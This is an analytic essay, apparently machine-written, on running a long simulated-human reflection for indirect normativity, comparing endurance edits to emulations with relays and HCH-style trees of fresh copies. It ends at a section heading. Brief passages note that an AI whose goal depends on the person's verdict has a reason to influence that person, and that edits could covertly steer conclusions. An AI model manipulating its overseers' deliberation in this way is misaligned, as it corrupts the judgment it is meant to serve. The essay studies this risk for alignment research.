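# Splitting a long reflection into short episodes by fresh copies, instead of editing people to endure it

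## Long reflection by simulated people, and why one mind might not last

Indirect normativity is a way of giving an AI a goal without stating it. The designers pick a process of reflection they trust and have the AI pursue whatever that process would conclude. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity* (2022) gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. This approach is appealing because nobody has a complete and correct list of human values, and anyone who tried to write one would probably leave out something important. A process of reflection at least allows omissions to be found and repaired.

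In some versions of the process, a computer simulation of a person does the thinking and might experience thousands of years of deliberation before reaching a conclusion. Nobody knows whether a human mind could do this and stay sane, motivated and recognizably itself. If it could not, two obvious options are to change the person so that they can bear it, or to split the work into short stretches and give each one to a new copy of the person as they were at the start.

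### Emulations, copies and subjective time

An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan the brain and then run a computer model with the same connections. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes this as one of two possible routes to superintelligence, alongside developing intelligent algorithms by hand.

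No human emulation exists, so all the evidence about how well one would endure a long reflection comes from ordinary people, other kinds of AI systems, and argument.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out in unusual detail what a society of emulations would look like. He assumed that emulations would be cheap and applied standard results from economics, physics and other fields. He also guessed that emulations would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability, which now looks wrong. But the properties that matter here hold whichever technology comes first, because they follow from an emulation being software.

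Copying is the most important of them. Loading an emulation onto blank hardware creates a second mind with exactly the same memories and habits as the first, and the two begin to differ only from that moment on. Hanson estimates that emulations could also afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of experienced time. An operator could therefore keep a copy of a person from one particular morning indefinitely, and start it again as often as they liked.

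An emulation's speed is adjustable too, so subjective time, meaning time as the emulated person experiences it, need not match the calendar. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson calls a kilo-em, lives through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. A subjective year would then cost about the same at any speed in that range, because faster hardware costs more per day but finishes in fewer days. At a million times human speed, ten thousand subjective years would take under four days.

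For people outside the simulation, a long reflection is therefore less absurd than it first sounds. But the person inside still has to live through all ten thousand years, however fast the simulation runs.

### The 2012 proposal

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned the general idea into a precise specification. He claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that an AI could pursue without caveats or restrictions and not obviously bring about something terrible. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

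The motive was partly time pressure. People building a powerful AI may be in a hurry, and moral philosophy does not go well in a hurry, so the proposal hands as much of the philosophy as possible to someone with no deadline. It works in three steps:

- Pick out a particular person's mind mathematically. The original version imagined a person in a box, and took the simplest model that fitted the record of what went in and what came out. Christiano later decided that the box was unnecessary.
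- Place the resulting emulation in a hypothetical environment with access to very powerful resources, above all an enormous computer.
- Adopt whatever values the emulation eventually settles on.

The word "hypothetical" is doing a lot of work here. The AI does not have to run the simulation, only to act on its best estimate of how the simulation would come out. A comparison with mathematics may help. The digit of pi in position ten to the power of one hundred is perfectly well defined, although nobody has calculated it. The emulation's verdict is well defined in the same way, and it is easier to guess at than the digit, since an AI with modest hardware could already work out that most people, after any amount of sane reflection, would not want everyone killed. It could then refine its estimate as it grew more capable. (It might also find that it could not estimate the answer well without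 actually running the simulation. In that case someone would really live through the reflection.)

The recipe sets no time limit on the reflection, which lasts until the person reaches a settled view. The person also has ample tools, including copies of themselves, because a computer powerful enough for this purpose could run further emulations. The person inside, not the designers, decides whether to work alone, recruit copies, or spend the first century designing a better procedure than either.

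Mental stability is a harder problem. Under the recipe, the AI's goal is whatever verdict the emulation eventually gives, even if the emulation has gone insane by then, say after 900 years. None of the three steps prevents this. A sensible person with a powerful computer would presumably take precautions, such as having a saved earlier copy check on them from time to time. But the scheme's safety then depends on the person thinking of these precautions while still well enough to take them.

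The designers cannot hand over every choice, because they still have to decide whose brain to use, at what point in that person's life to begin, what the surroundings are like, and how much of bodily life to simulate. Hungry people tend to reason worse and give less, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But having been hungry is also part of how people come to care about the hunger of others, so removing it changes the person before the reflection starts.

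Christiano came to worry that the hypothetical person's circumstances were too far from anyone's real life. People in so strange a position might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. His later versions rely more on real people, who deliberate in the real world while their AI keeps them safe. This removes some of the strangeness but may not make the process shorter. He still imagined the final evaluation coming after a very long time, and he expected most people involved to eventually become emulations, partly for the speed.

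### What could go wrong over thousands of years

The longest documented human life lasted 122 years. A thousand-year reflection would last about eight times as long, and a ten-thousand-year one roughly twice as long as recorded history. An emulation need not have strokes or dementia, because its builders can leave tissue decay out of the model, so the remaining worries are psychological.

Tedium is the most familiar reason one mind might not last. There is plenty to think about in ethics, but one person thinking about it for millennia will eventually have heard all of their own arguments. This threatens the scheme because a bored person can easily escape by declaring the question settled, and people outside could not tell that verdict from one that took ten thousand years of thought to reach.

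Isolation is worse here than in most imagined futures because it is partly deliberate. The AI's goal depends on what the person concludes, so the AI has a reason to influence the person if it can. The natural defense is to block all messages, visitors and news, which means any company has to come from inside the simulation. Copies of the same person could provide it, but they would share the same blind spots. Simulated friends could too, but over a thousand years their opinions would help decide the outcome.

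The person might also lose motivation. People keep at difficult work because of deadlines, colleagues, money, and the knowledge that they will not live forever, and most of these are missing in a comfortable virtual world with no end date. The person would start with a strong reason to care, because the future of everyone they knew depends on the answer. But three thousand years into the reflection, those people would be a distant memory, and the person might well have become much more interested in their own virtual life than in the question they were asked.

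Hanson gives a different reason for doubt that would apply even to someone who stayed happy, sociable and hard-working. He argues that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, grow inflexible as they adapt to particular environments. Experience causes this inflexibility, so simulating a brain without tissue decay would not prevent it. In his scenario, most emulations work near peak productivity at a subjective age of fifty or more. Within "a subjective few centuries" they can no longer compete with younger emulations and have to retire. If we read "a few" as three, a ten-thousand-year reflection would last more than thirty such careers.

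Hanson's argument is an analogy, and no brain has ever been old enough to test it. He is also describing a labor market, where workers have to retire once they become somewhat worse than their competitors. A four-hundred-year-old who can no longer compete might still be a good philosopher, so his figure of a few centuries should not be read as an estimate of when a mind stops working.

On the other hand, inflexibility seems especially damaging for this job. The 2012 recipe requires waiting until the person's values settle. Values can settle because the person has found the best answer they can, or because they have lost the ability to change their mind, and the recipe includes no way to distinguish the two. If minds do become less flexible with experience, every sufficiently long reflection will converge on an answer, and the convergence will be weak evidence that the answer is right.

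Even very slow deterioration adds up. In one of Christiano's later sketches, people look at who they have become after a short period, such as an hour, and say what fraction of their value was lost by replacing their former self with this new person. The scheme multiplies together the fractions that remain after each hour. He meant this mainly as a way to catch an AI tampering with people, and he thought the method of aggregation had many problems. A thousand years contains about 8.8 million hours, so at a loss of one part in ten million per hour, about 42% of the original value would remain after a thousand years, and less than 0.02% after ten thousand. To keep 99% for a thousand years, the hourly loss would have to stay near one part in a billion. Real losses would be less regular, and some would reverse themselves, so these figures are only illustrative. They cover any kind of loss, including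 value drift, which is a change in someone's values over time that they would not have endorsed beforehand.

### Two remedies

The first remedy keeps the single thinker. In continuous reflection, one simulated person thinks for a very long subjective time with memory intact throughout. To make this bearable, the designers could apply endurance edits, which are changes to the person's drives or emotions, such as less boredom or loneliness, meant to let them keep deliberating. They could make the edits once, before the reflection starts, or adjust the person whenever trouble appears. Hanson doubts that anyone could usefully reorganize an emulated brain, because complex brains are so poorly understood, but he expects a limited set of tweaks to be possible. He thinks these are more likely to weaken inclinations, for instance toward art, sex or parenting, than to remove any large human capacity.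 An endurance edit would be roughly as large a change as weakening one of these inclinations.

The second remedy leaves the person unedited and splits the reflection into short episodes. The designers save one state of the person, the starting snapshot, and run a fresh copy from it for a single episode, which can last from minutes to months. Before the episode ends, the copy writes down what it has worked out. The next copy starts from the same snapshot, remembers nothing of the earlier episode, reads the notes and carries on. Passing notes, files or answers from one copy to another is called a handoff, and a sequence of episodes is called a relay. Designers can also arrange episodes in a tree, where each copy passes sub-questions to further copies and combines their answers. Christiano's HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the best-known definition of this kind. A thousand years of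 thinking would take twelve thousand copies in month-long episodes, or about 365,000 in day-long episodes.

Hanson's book describes something close to using fresh copies for short episodes, but for economic rather than ethical reasons. His emulations routinely make "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday and end or retire by its close, often after a task of about an hour. He expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation economy because they cut costs by a factor of two or three. The employer loses whatever the worker would have learned from the task.

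## Editing people so that they can endure long reflection

An endurance edit would change whatever makes a person unable or unwilling to go on thinking. The most obvious cause is boredom, followed by loneliness. Mental fatigue is another cause, because a faithful copy of a brain would still get sleepy and concentrate badly at the end of a long day. The person may also grieve, because from their perspective they have left behind everyone they knew, and over the centuries they may lose simulated friends as well. Designers could also remove the wish to stop directly, whatever feeling caused it. This would be more drastic than reducing boredom, because a person who cannot want to stop has also lost a way of telling anyone that something is wrong.

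The simplest schedule is a single change before the reflection begins. The designers reduce how lonely the person gets, check the result and make no further changes. But they have to guess at the start how lonely the person will be in year three thousand. The person will still break down if they guess too low, and will hardly need other people from the start if they guess too high.

The designers could avoid the guess by reviewing the person every ten subjective years and changing only what needs changing. But a ten-thousand-year reflection would then include a thousand reviews. If each review had a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the person's judgment without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 63%.

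Software could also monitor the emulation and intervene whenever its distress passed some threshold. Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a similar arrangement in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then tries to make safe and useful. When the company's staff object to a pattern in her thinking, software automatically alters her neural parameters to remove it, with the aim of leaving the rest of her intact. They also consider a gentler measure, in which the company monitors Emma and keeps her out of brain states known to go with pain in humans.

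Automatic adjustment would act fastest, but sometimes an argument causes the distress. Suppose a person gets upset whenever they come close to concluding that their own way of life did great harm. If software removes the distress each time, they will consider that conclusion with little emotion and may never grasp how serious it is.

### The case for editing

The main attraction of editing people is that one thinker keeps everything they have learned. Someone who has spent two hundred years on ethics remembers which arguments failed and why, and has a feel for how the questions connect. They don't have to reconstruct this from somebody else's notes. A mild edit seems a small sacrifice if it lets them do another two hundred years of such work.

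Mild edits also have familiar precedents. People are more patient and less likely to give up after a good night's sleep, and nobody thinks their opinions that day are less their own. Successful treatment for depression can change a person more, restoring their interest in things and their ability to work. An edit that returned a weary emulation to how it felt in the first week might change it no more than such treatment changes a patient.

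Editing people to endure reflection becomes less like therapy as the reflection gets longer. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) defines an enhancement as an intervention that adds a new capacity or improves some part of a person beyond its normal healthy state. Being content after a month alone is within the normal human range, so an edit that makes this possible is something like therapy. There is no normal range to restore after three thousand years alone, so an edit that keeps someone content for that long would be an enhancement.

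Unlike most things that change people, an edit can be chosen and then checked. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, list a greater capacity to withstand adversity as a possible benefit of modifying digital minds. Among other safeguards, they suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind observe a modification's effects and then approve or veto it. In a long reflection, the designers could save the person, run the edited version for a year, and then wake the saved version to question its successor and read the successor's writing. This check would miss any damage that took longer than a year to appear, and the saved version might be too easily impressed by a successor who was cheerful, articulate and familiar. Consent given in advance also helps, but Bradley and Saad point out that a person who agrees at one stage may not agree later, once their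 psychology has changed.

### Boredom and other feelings as information

The most direct worry about an endurance edit is that it might change the person's verdict. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that each part of the brain evolved to work while the other parts behave as usual, so changing one part may upset several others. He gives the example of Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which children are extremely sociable and lack the normal fear of strangers. One explanation is that the frontal areas of their brains are no larger than usual but other areas have shrunk, so signals from the frontal areas dominate. By the same logic, weakening loneliness would also strengthen whatever loneliness had been suppressing. In *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky (2009) advised creating entirely new emotions slowly and conservatively, even with superintelligent help. Damping an existing emotion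 is presumably easier, but it still alters a system that nobody understands well.

Bostrom and Sandberg propose sorting risky enhancements from safer ones by asking of each, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" A good answer might be that conditions have changed since our ancestors' time, that evolution had no way to produce the change, or that the change helps with something we value but does little for survival and reproduction. If nobody can find a good answer, the existing trait probably does something useful that the designers have overlooked.

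Boredom seems to have at least one use, which is to help people notice when a line of thought has stopped being productive. For example, a person might have a thousand years to think, with each new line of thought having a one in fifty chance of leading somewhere and the good ones showing promise within a year. If unedited, they would get bored with each dead end after a year and drop it. Leaving aside the time spent following up successes, they would try a thousand lines of thought and find about twenty good ones. If editing removed the boredom and they stayed with each line for fifty years because the work still felt fresh, they would try only twenty, and the chance that none of them was good would be about 67%.

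To an observer, the edited person would seem to be doing better. They would be calm and hard-working, but they would keep refining an argument they should have abandoned decades earlier.

The numbers are invented, and changing one of them reverses the result. If good ideas took five years to show promise, the person who gave up after one year would never find any, while the edited person would have a 33% chance of finding at least one. Boredom is a crude rule for when to stop, and evolution didn't tune it for moral philosophy. Bostrom and Sandberg make a similar point about attention. Our ancestors had to notice predators and had little need to shut out distractions, so people today may be more distractible than is good for them, and drugs that improve concentration might benefit them. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an update of the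 same work, add that stimulants improve focus but reduce more relaxed and meandering kinds of thought. That might be a loss for a philosopher, since people often notice that they have been asking the wrong question while their minds are wandering.

An explicit rule, such as reviewing every project once a month and dropping those that had stalled, would partly replace boredom. But deciding whether a month's work was worthwhile depends partly on a sense of what is interesting, and the edit has interfered with that sense.

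Supporters of editing can also reply that the unedited person is a poor standard of comparison, because by year five hundred they may be desperate, and desperation distorts judgment too. This seems right, so a changed verdict is not automatically a worse one. But it supports weakening a feeling much more than removing it. Bostrom and Sandberg are wary of drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep has functions that nobody understands well. Similar caution seems sensible for most of the feelings on the list. Grief and loneliness need particular care, because the reflection is supposed to help answer how much it matters to lose people. The worry has some experimental support, since laboratory studies have found that a single dose of a common antidepressant can shift healthy volunteers' judgments about moral dilemmas.

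### Contentment that proves nothing

Suppose the edit works, and in the two-thousandth year of reflection the person reports being perfectly happy to continue. That doesn't show that the arrangement is all right, for a reason the philosopher Jon Elster explained in *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is whether people get what they want, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But he only stopped wanting them because he could not have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and doubts that they can justify the situation that produced them. According to the book's preface, if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever anyone did to them.

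An endurance edit comes close to that limit. It is meant to make the person content with conditions they would otherwise find unbearable, and a good enough edit would do so whether the conditions were acceptable or terrible. The person's contentment is therefore evidence that the edit worked, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how well they are being treated.

Two papers suggest decent replies. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that people form in response to their options are rational and worth pursuing. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, distinguishes the fox from someone who knows their options are limited and deliberately learns to want what they can have. On Colburn's account, adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because the influence that forms them is covert. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes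 sour if he saw that he thought so only because they were out of reach. Someone who asks for an edit after reading a description of it and understanding its purpose is much more like the person who adapts deliberately. This reply works best for a single edit made at the start. It does little to defend software that quietly removes distress whenever it appears, particularly if the software works only while the person is unaware of it.

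The fox changed his own mind, but engineers would change the emulation's. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, discuss cases closer to this one. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose makers designed it to want to dive into the Sun for science, and it does so with immense pleasure. Robo-Jeeves is a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating willing servants if they enjoy their work and their desires would survive good reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. They think designers should give any AI with human-level moral status a proper appreciation of its own worth, and enough time and freedom to explore other values and perhaps change its own.

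By these standards, an emulated volunteer starts in a better position than Sun Probe. The volunteer had a childhood, met people who disagreed with them, and chose the task as an adult. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this kind of history matters a great deal. They contrast Sun Probe with a second probe that grows up slowly, considers other lives and then freely chooses the same mission. Making the volunteer somewhat less lonely does not undo the volunteer's history, but removing their wish to stop comes much closer to doing so, because they can then rethink every value except their commitment to the job.

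In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) holds that a lack of self-respect is a flaw whether someone is born with it or learns it, so presumably it would also be a flaw if an edit caused it. He concedes that classical utilitarians will probably disagree, since a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure and very little suffering. They would judge an endurance edit mainly by whether the person really feels better.

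### Who holds the controls

Anyone who can adjust a thinker's feelings can influence their conclusions without directly changing any of their beliefs. Suppose the thinker is weighing two theories, and the software relieves fatigue slightly faster when they work on one of them. Over several centuries, they will probably spend more time on that theory and find more reasons to believe it. They may become sincerely convinced of it, with good arguments, and not know that anyone interfered.

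Emma's company does this more brutally. Its methods include repeatedly making her feel stress, anxiety or fear in connection with unwanted thoughts until she stops having them, and it shapes her so that the resulting values feel authentic to her. Relieving boredom is kinder, but it could be used to train someone in much the same way.

One reply is to write the rule for editing into the specification before the reflection starts. In Christiano's 2012 recipe, the reflection is a mathematical definition that perhaps nobody will ever run in full, so it doesn't need an operator. Any edit would have to appear in the definition, where other people could inspect it. This protection is substantial if the edit is one fixed change, but weaker if an automatic system makes the edits, because inspectors could read the whole rule and still fail to predict what it would do to someone over three thousand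 years.

Another reply is to let the person being edited control the edits. This removes the outside manipulator, but someone who turns down their own guilt in a weak moment then has less guilt to stop them from turning it down further. Bostrom and Shulman warn about changes of this sort, where people fail to foresee the drawbacks of a new motive, which then makes them unwilling to reverse the change. Requiring approval from an earlier saved version of the person would interrupt this process, provided that the edited person could not switch the requirement off.

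### Knowing that someone could edit you

People might suffer from knowing that they could be edited, even if nobody ever edits them. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has said he was not sure how he would react if he knew that his "mind and emotions and state of tiredness were open to manipulation." He was criticizing plans that rely on simulating people for long periods. He argued that everyone would immediately see the flaws in a proposal to lock AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years to see what they came up with, but that people become more accepting once the plan involves a simulation. He thought such projects could work, but only with careful planning that involved psychologists and some anthropologists.

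Besides making people uneasy, the possibility of being edited gives someone doing philosophy a reason to doubt their own judgment. When an argument suddenly seems convincing, they have to wonder whether it is a good argument or whether someone has weakened their doubts. Feeling calm about this shouldn't reassure them, since an edit could produce the calm too. A cautious thinker might distrust all of their own conclusions, and then the reflection would never reach a stable answer.

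The designers could keep the possibility of editing secret, but then the edits would be covert, and the designers could no longer use Colburn's distinction to excuse them. They could also edit people to remove the suspicion, but doing so would show that it was justified. It would be better to make one edit, describe it fully to the person, and give them a way to verify that nothing else has changed. Fresh copies would need a similar assurance, because an operator who can edit a running emulation can also edit a saved one.

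### The cost of finding an edit that works

Bradley and Saad argue more broadly that making digital minds safe is in tension with treating them well. If a system merits moral consideration, the usual methods of aligning it are likely to wrong it. Bradley and Saad list ten such wrongs, including suffering, deception, brainwashing and confinement. They argue that the obvious fixes tend to fail, though not that an ethical method is impossible. Disabling Emma's pain center, for example, might reduce her suffering but would probably also impair her ability to function. They add that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is different from preventing suffering.

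Anyone who wanted a verdict from a long reflection would have the same incentive, because they need a thinker who keeps working and does not complain. An edit that suppressed the complaints but left the misery would pass the most obvious tests.

Developing the edits would also require testing them on people. Emma goes through about ten million subjective years at a single stage of testing before the company considers her ready for limited use. An endurance edit might need far less, but the only direct way to learn whether it works for a thousand years is to run an edited person for that long. Testing twenty candidate edits once each would take twenty thousand subjective years, twice as long as a ten-thousand-year reflection, and the subjects whose edits failed would have to live through the failures.

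## How one long reflection becomes many short ones

Most people can think hard for a week without any modification to their brain. Designers who split a long reflection into week-long episodes rely on this, but they must then combine several hundred thousand separate weeks into one piece of thinking.

### One episode, and then the next

For each episode, an operator would load the starting snapshot, give the fresh copy the question and any earlier notes, and let it work with books and a computer for a set time, such as a week. The operator would then save what the copy had written, end the run and start the next one.

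It would make sense to brief the person before saving the snapshot. If they had agreed to the plan, practiced writing notes for a stranger, and gone to bed expecting to wake up in a simulation, each copy would lose little time to shock. Otherwise, every copy would spend its first day finding out where it was, and the operators would have to explain the situation half a million times.

Every copy starts in the same state, so only its inputs can make one episode differ from another. If the simulation is deterministic, two copies that wake in the same room and read the same notes will think the same thoughts and write the same page. Rerunning an episode therefore achieves nothing unless the operators change the input, even if only by a random number at the top of the notes. They can also store every output and reuse it whenever the same input recurs. Ought, a research organization that studied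 how to break difficult thinking into small pieces, suggests this in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Ought had human workers in mind, who would repeat themselves only roughly, whereas an emulation could do so exactly.

### The relay

A relay is the simplest way to connect the episodes. Ought calls it iteration and imagines workers who each have 15 minutes. Write H(x, k, notes) for what a worker produces when given the task x, the number k of workers still to come, and the notes of the worker before. A relay of three is then

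H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

The innermost worker goes first, starting with blank notes, and two more workers follow. The second reads the first's notes, and the third reads the second's notes and gives the final answer. The only other condition is that the notes must be short enough for one worker to write and the next to read in the time available.

The relay would work badly without the counter k. If copies of a sensible person didn't know how many more were coming, they would probably all keep their options open and leave the conclusion to a later copy. With the counter, a copy with four hundred thousand successors can spend its week on a long shot, while a copy with three can start writing up.

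A ten-thousand-year reflection split into one-week episodes would take about 521,800 episodes. At a million times human speed, each week would last about 0.6 seconds for people outside the simulation. The episodes have to run in order because each copy needs its predecessor's notes, so adding more computers would not make the reflection finish sooner.

### The tree

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, used the question of where to go on holiday to explain the tree to Filan (2021). One copy looks up how much the flights cost, another finds which places have the right climate, and a third checks the travel restrictions. The original copy reads their answers and chooses a destination. If the copy looking into flights finds its task too large, it can divide that task as well.

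Arithmetic can be split up in the same way, and its answers are less open to dispute. Ought uses the example of multiplying 351 by 5,019. A copy could ask others for 300 times 5,019, 50 times 5,019 and 1 times 5,019. It would then add their answers, 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, to get 1,761,669. The first copy has to trust the three answers or spend time checking them, and the copies who did the multiplying don't need to know what the products were for.

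Trees are awkward to run with real workers, because a worker who sends out sub-questions has to wait for the answers. If the worker's clock keeps running, the whole tree has to finish within that worker's 15 minutes. If the clock stops, the worker gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to replace the waiting worker with a new one, who continues from written notes but loses anything the first didn't write down. Emulations avoid this problem because the operator can freeze a copy in the middle of a thought, run everything below it in the tree, and then restart it with the answers. The copy will notice no gap.

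A tree also needs a limit on its growth, so Ought would give each question a budget of calls. A copy that asks a sub-question decides how much of its own budget the sub-question may use, and gets back whatever is left over. Careless delegation therefore leaves the copy with fewer calls for other sub-questions. The top copy's first few choices matter a lot, because a question that gets one percent of the budget will get about one percent of the thinking.

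A conscientious copy might not answer its sub-question. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* applies to trees of this kind Joe Collman's argument that someone who wants to do as much good as possible may decide that a different answer would be more useful than the one requested. For example, a copy with a small question about population ethics might conclude that the whole reflection had started from a mistake, and write about that instead. Its warning could be the most valuable answer in the tree, but if many copies did this, the copies above them wouldn't get the parts of the argument they had asked for.

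### Considered judgment

Christiano described the same sort of delegation mathematically before he gave HCH its name. He wanted to define a person's considered judgment about a question, and he began by representing questions and answers as files of at most one gigabyte on a particular computer.

The person receives a question file, Q, and has a few days to work on it. They can do whatever they normally would, such as write programs, run experiments or talk to a friend. They also have an oracle, J, which reads any question file and immediately writes an answer file. At the end, the person writes an answer, which Christiano calls R[Q, J] because it depends on the question and the oracle. It also depends on the person and their surroundings, but he holds those fixed, so every run covers the same few days, with only Q and J changing.

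Now let R[J] be the function that gives the person's answer to every possible question when their oracle is J. R[J] is itself an oracle, and it should be at least as good as J, since the person can always ask J, look over the reply and improve on it. The person could then use R[J] as their oracle and produce something better again. J is the person's considered judgment if this no longer makes any difference, which is to say if

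J = R[J].

The oracle already gives the answer that the person would give after working for several days with the oracle's help. Philosophers call a state like this, in which further reflection doesn't change someone's views, a reflective equilibrium.

Christiano's example is chess. Asked whether White can win from some position, the person lists White's possible moves and asks the oracle, for each one, whether White wins with Black to play. If any reply is yes, White wins. The person would deal with each of those positions in the same way, and they can recognize checkmate without help. So if the oracle is right about all the positions one move further on, the person is right about this one, and by induction their considered judgment about chess can be perfect even if they are a mediocre player. (They do have to make sure that the game cannot go round in circles, or two positions could each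 depend on the other.)

For any person, at least one J satisfies the equation, provided that J may answer at random. This follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result in topology. Randomness is needed for cases such as a contrary person who, on one particular question, asks the oracle that same question and then says the opposite. No fixed answer works here, because the person's answer would always differ from the oracle's. But if the oracle says yes with probability p, the person says yes with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities are equal when p is one half.

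The equation can also have too many solutions. A lazy person might pass every question straight to the oracle and copy out the reply. R[Q, J] is then J(Q), so the equation reduces to J(Q) = J(Q), and every oracle satisfies it, including one that gives the same answer to every question. An oracle that satisfies the equation could also be harmful.

### A relay inside a tree

Copies can use the oracle to work in sequence as well as to split a question into parts. Suppose someone wants the result of a computation, C, that would take far longer than a few days. In Christiano's method, they advance C by one step, call what remains C′, and ask the oracle for the result of C′. The copy that answers advances it by another step and asks the oracle about the rest, and so on until the computation finishes.

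The same trick can work for a philosophical reflection. The question file would hold the original problem, the notes so far, and the number of episodes left. A copy would read the file, work for a week, and write a new file with better notes and a counter one lower. It would then send the new file to the oracle and give the oracle's answer as its own. The copy that finds the counter at zero would answer from the notes. Each copy except the last asks exactly one question, so a ten-thousand-year relay of one-week episodes is a tree with a branching factor of one and about 521,800 levels.

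This is useful because designers don't have to choose between the two arrangements in advance. Each copy might pass its notes to a single successor for a hundred episodes, until one notices that the problem has split into six independent parts and asks about all six at once. Ought also describes trees in which no answer is final. New workers keep making small improvements to each answer, and when an answer changes, the system marks the work that relied on it as out of date.

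In principle, either arrangement can carry out any computation, since each worker could perform one step of a simple computer's program and pass the result on. But this is little evidence that either arrangement can do philosophy well. Workers who only follow a machine's rules contribute none of their own judgment, which was the reason for using people.

### HCH

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which first appeared in 2016, Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would say if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name HCH is also recursive, since its last H stands for HCH.

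Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* gives a version of the definition in two stages, which may be easier to follow. In the first, a machine imitates a person who has no special help. In the second, the imitated person gets a machine of their own. Repeating the second stage forever produces an infinite tree of copies. Nobody could run such a tree, so HCH is an ideal for real systems to approximate, either by running some of the copies or by only predicting what they would write.

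In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader, Richard Kennaway, pointed out an obvious gap in the idea. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same, as will the copy's copy, and nobody will ever work on the question. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that this depends on how Hugh uses the machine. If he answers easy questions himself and splits hard ones into easier parts, the questions keep shrinking until copies can answer them directly and pass the answers back up. For example, a copy trying to prove a theorem might ask for three lemmas, and a copy given one of those lemmas might be able to prove it directly. Vaniver added that copies in different branches of the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

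Kennaway concluded that Hugh should only ask questions that are smaller than his own, in some well-defined sense. Christiano agreed that something has to stop the recursion. Otherwise, he wrote, the definition of HCH allows more than one answer even for a given person, and anyone relying on it would have to rule out the bad ones. A counter that falls by one at each level is a crude way to stop the recursion. It guarantees that the tree ends, but it doesn't make the questions at the bottom easy enough to answer.

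Rafael Harth, also commenting on the post, noted that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the person and the time each copy has to think. Both matter a great deal. Christiano gives the example of a four-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction, because they would not think to ask how to approach the question. An adult with only a few seconds per question might do no better. Christiano hopes there is a threshold somewhere between a four-year-old and a thoughtful adult, above which a person with a few days at a time can eventually work out almost anything. He thinks this is fairly clear for mathematical questions like chess and less certain elsewhere.

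Even a small tree contains a lot of thinking. Suppose that there are ten levels, that each copy above the bottom level asks ten questions, and that each copy works for one day. There is one copy at the top, then ten, then a hundred, and finally a billion on the tenth level. That makes 1,111,111,111 copies, or about 1.11 billion person-days, which is about three million person-years. This is roughly three hundred times as much thinking as in a ten-thousand-year relay, and no copy lives for longer than a day. (A reader chose these numbers when asking Christiano how hard a problem such a tree could solve. He guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also use pointers to data, and said that most people were less optimistic.)

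The tree could also finish much sooner than a relay. If every copy sent out all ten of its questions at once, the longest chain of copies waiting for each other would be ten copies, and the whole tree might take ten subjective days. But every copy would have to know at the start which ten questions to ask. Someone working on a hard problem usually needs the answer to one question before they can think of the next. If every question had to wait for the one before it, the copies would run one at a time and the tree would take three million subjective years.

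Ninety percent of the copies in this tree are on the bottom level. They see only their own small question and cannot ask anyone for help, so most of those three million years would go to tasks that a person can understand and finish in a day. The copy at the top has one day to frame the problem, read ten answers and state the conclusion.

### Strong HCH

In the original version of HCH, a copy asks a question and gets one answer. If the answer is unclear, the asker can only put a new question to a fresh copy, which won't know what the previous copy meant. Christiano later proposed a stronger version, and many people now call the original "weak HCH".

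In strong HCH, as Ought describes it, a copy can hold a conversation with another copy. The reply to its first message comes with a pointer, which is a label for the state the other copy was in after replying. When the first copy uses the pointer to send a follow-up, the other copy carries on from that state and remembers the earlier exchange. The first copy can also go back to an older pointer and try a different follow-up, or give the pointer to a third copy, which can then question the second copy from that state.

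Pointers can also refer to data. A copy summarizing a very long book can have a pointer to each chapter instead of the full text, open the first few pages, and send the other pointers to copies who will read those chapters. Without pointers, no copy could deal with anything too long to fit into a single message.

Ought could not do all of this with real people, because nobody can save a worker's state of mind and return to it later. Instead, it gave a new worker the written record of the conversation and hoped that this was enough. With emulations, the brain state itself could be saved.

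If short episodes are meant to keep people sane, there must be a limit on resuming copies for follow-up questions, because a resumed copy is no longer fresh. If other copies consulted it a thousand times in succession, for a day each time, it would live through nearly three years of questions. The designers would have to cap the total time along any chain of follow-ups as well as the length of each session.

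### Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval

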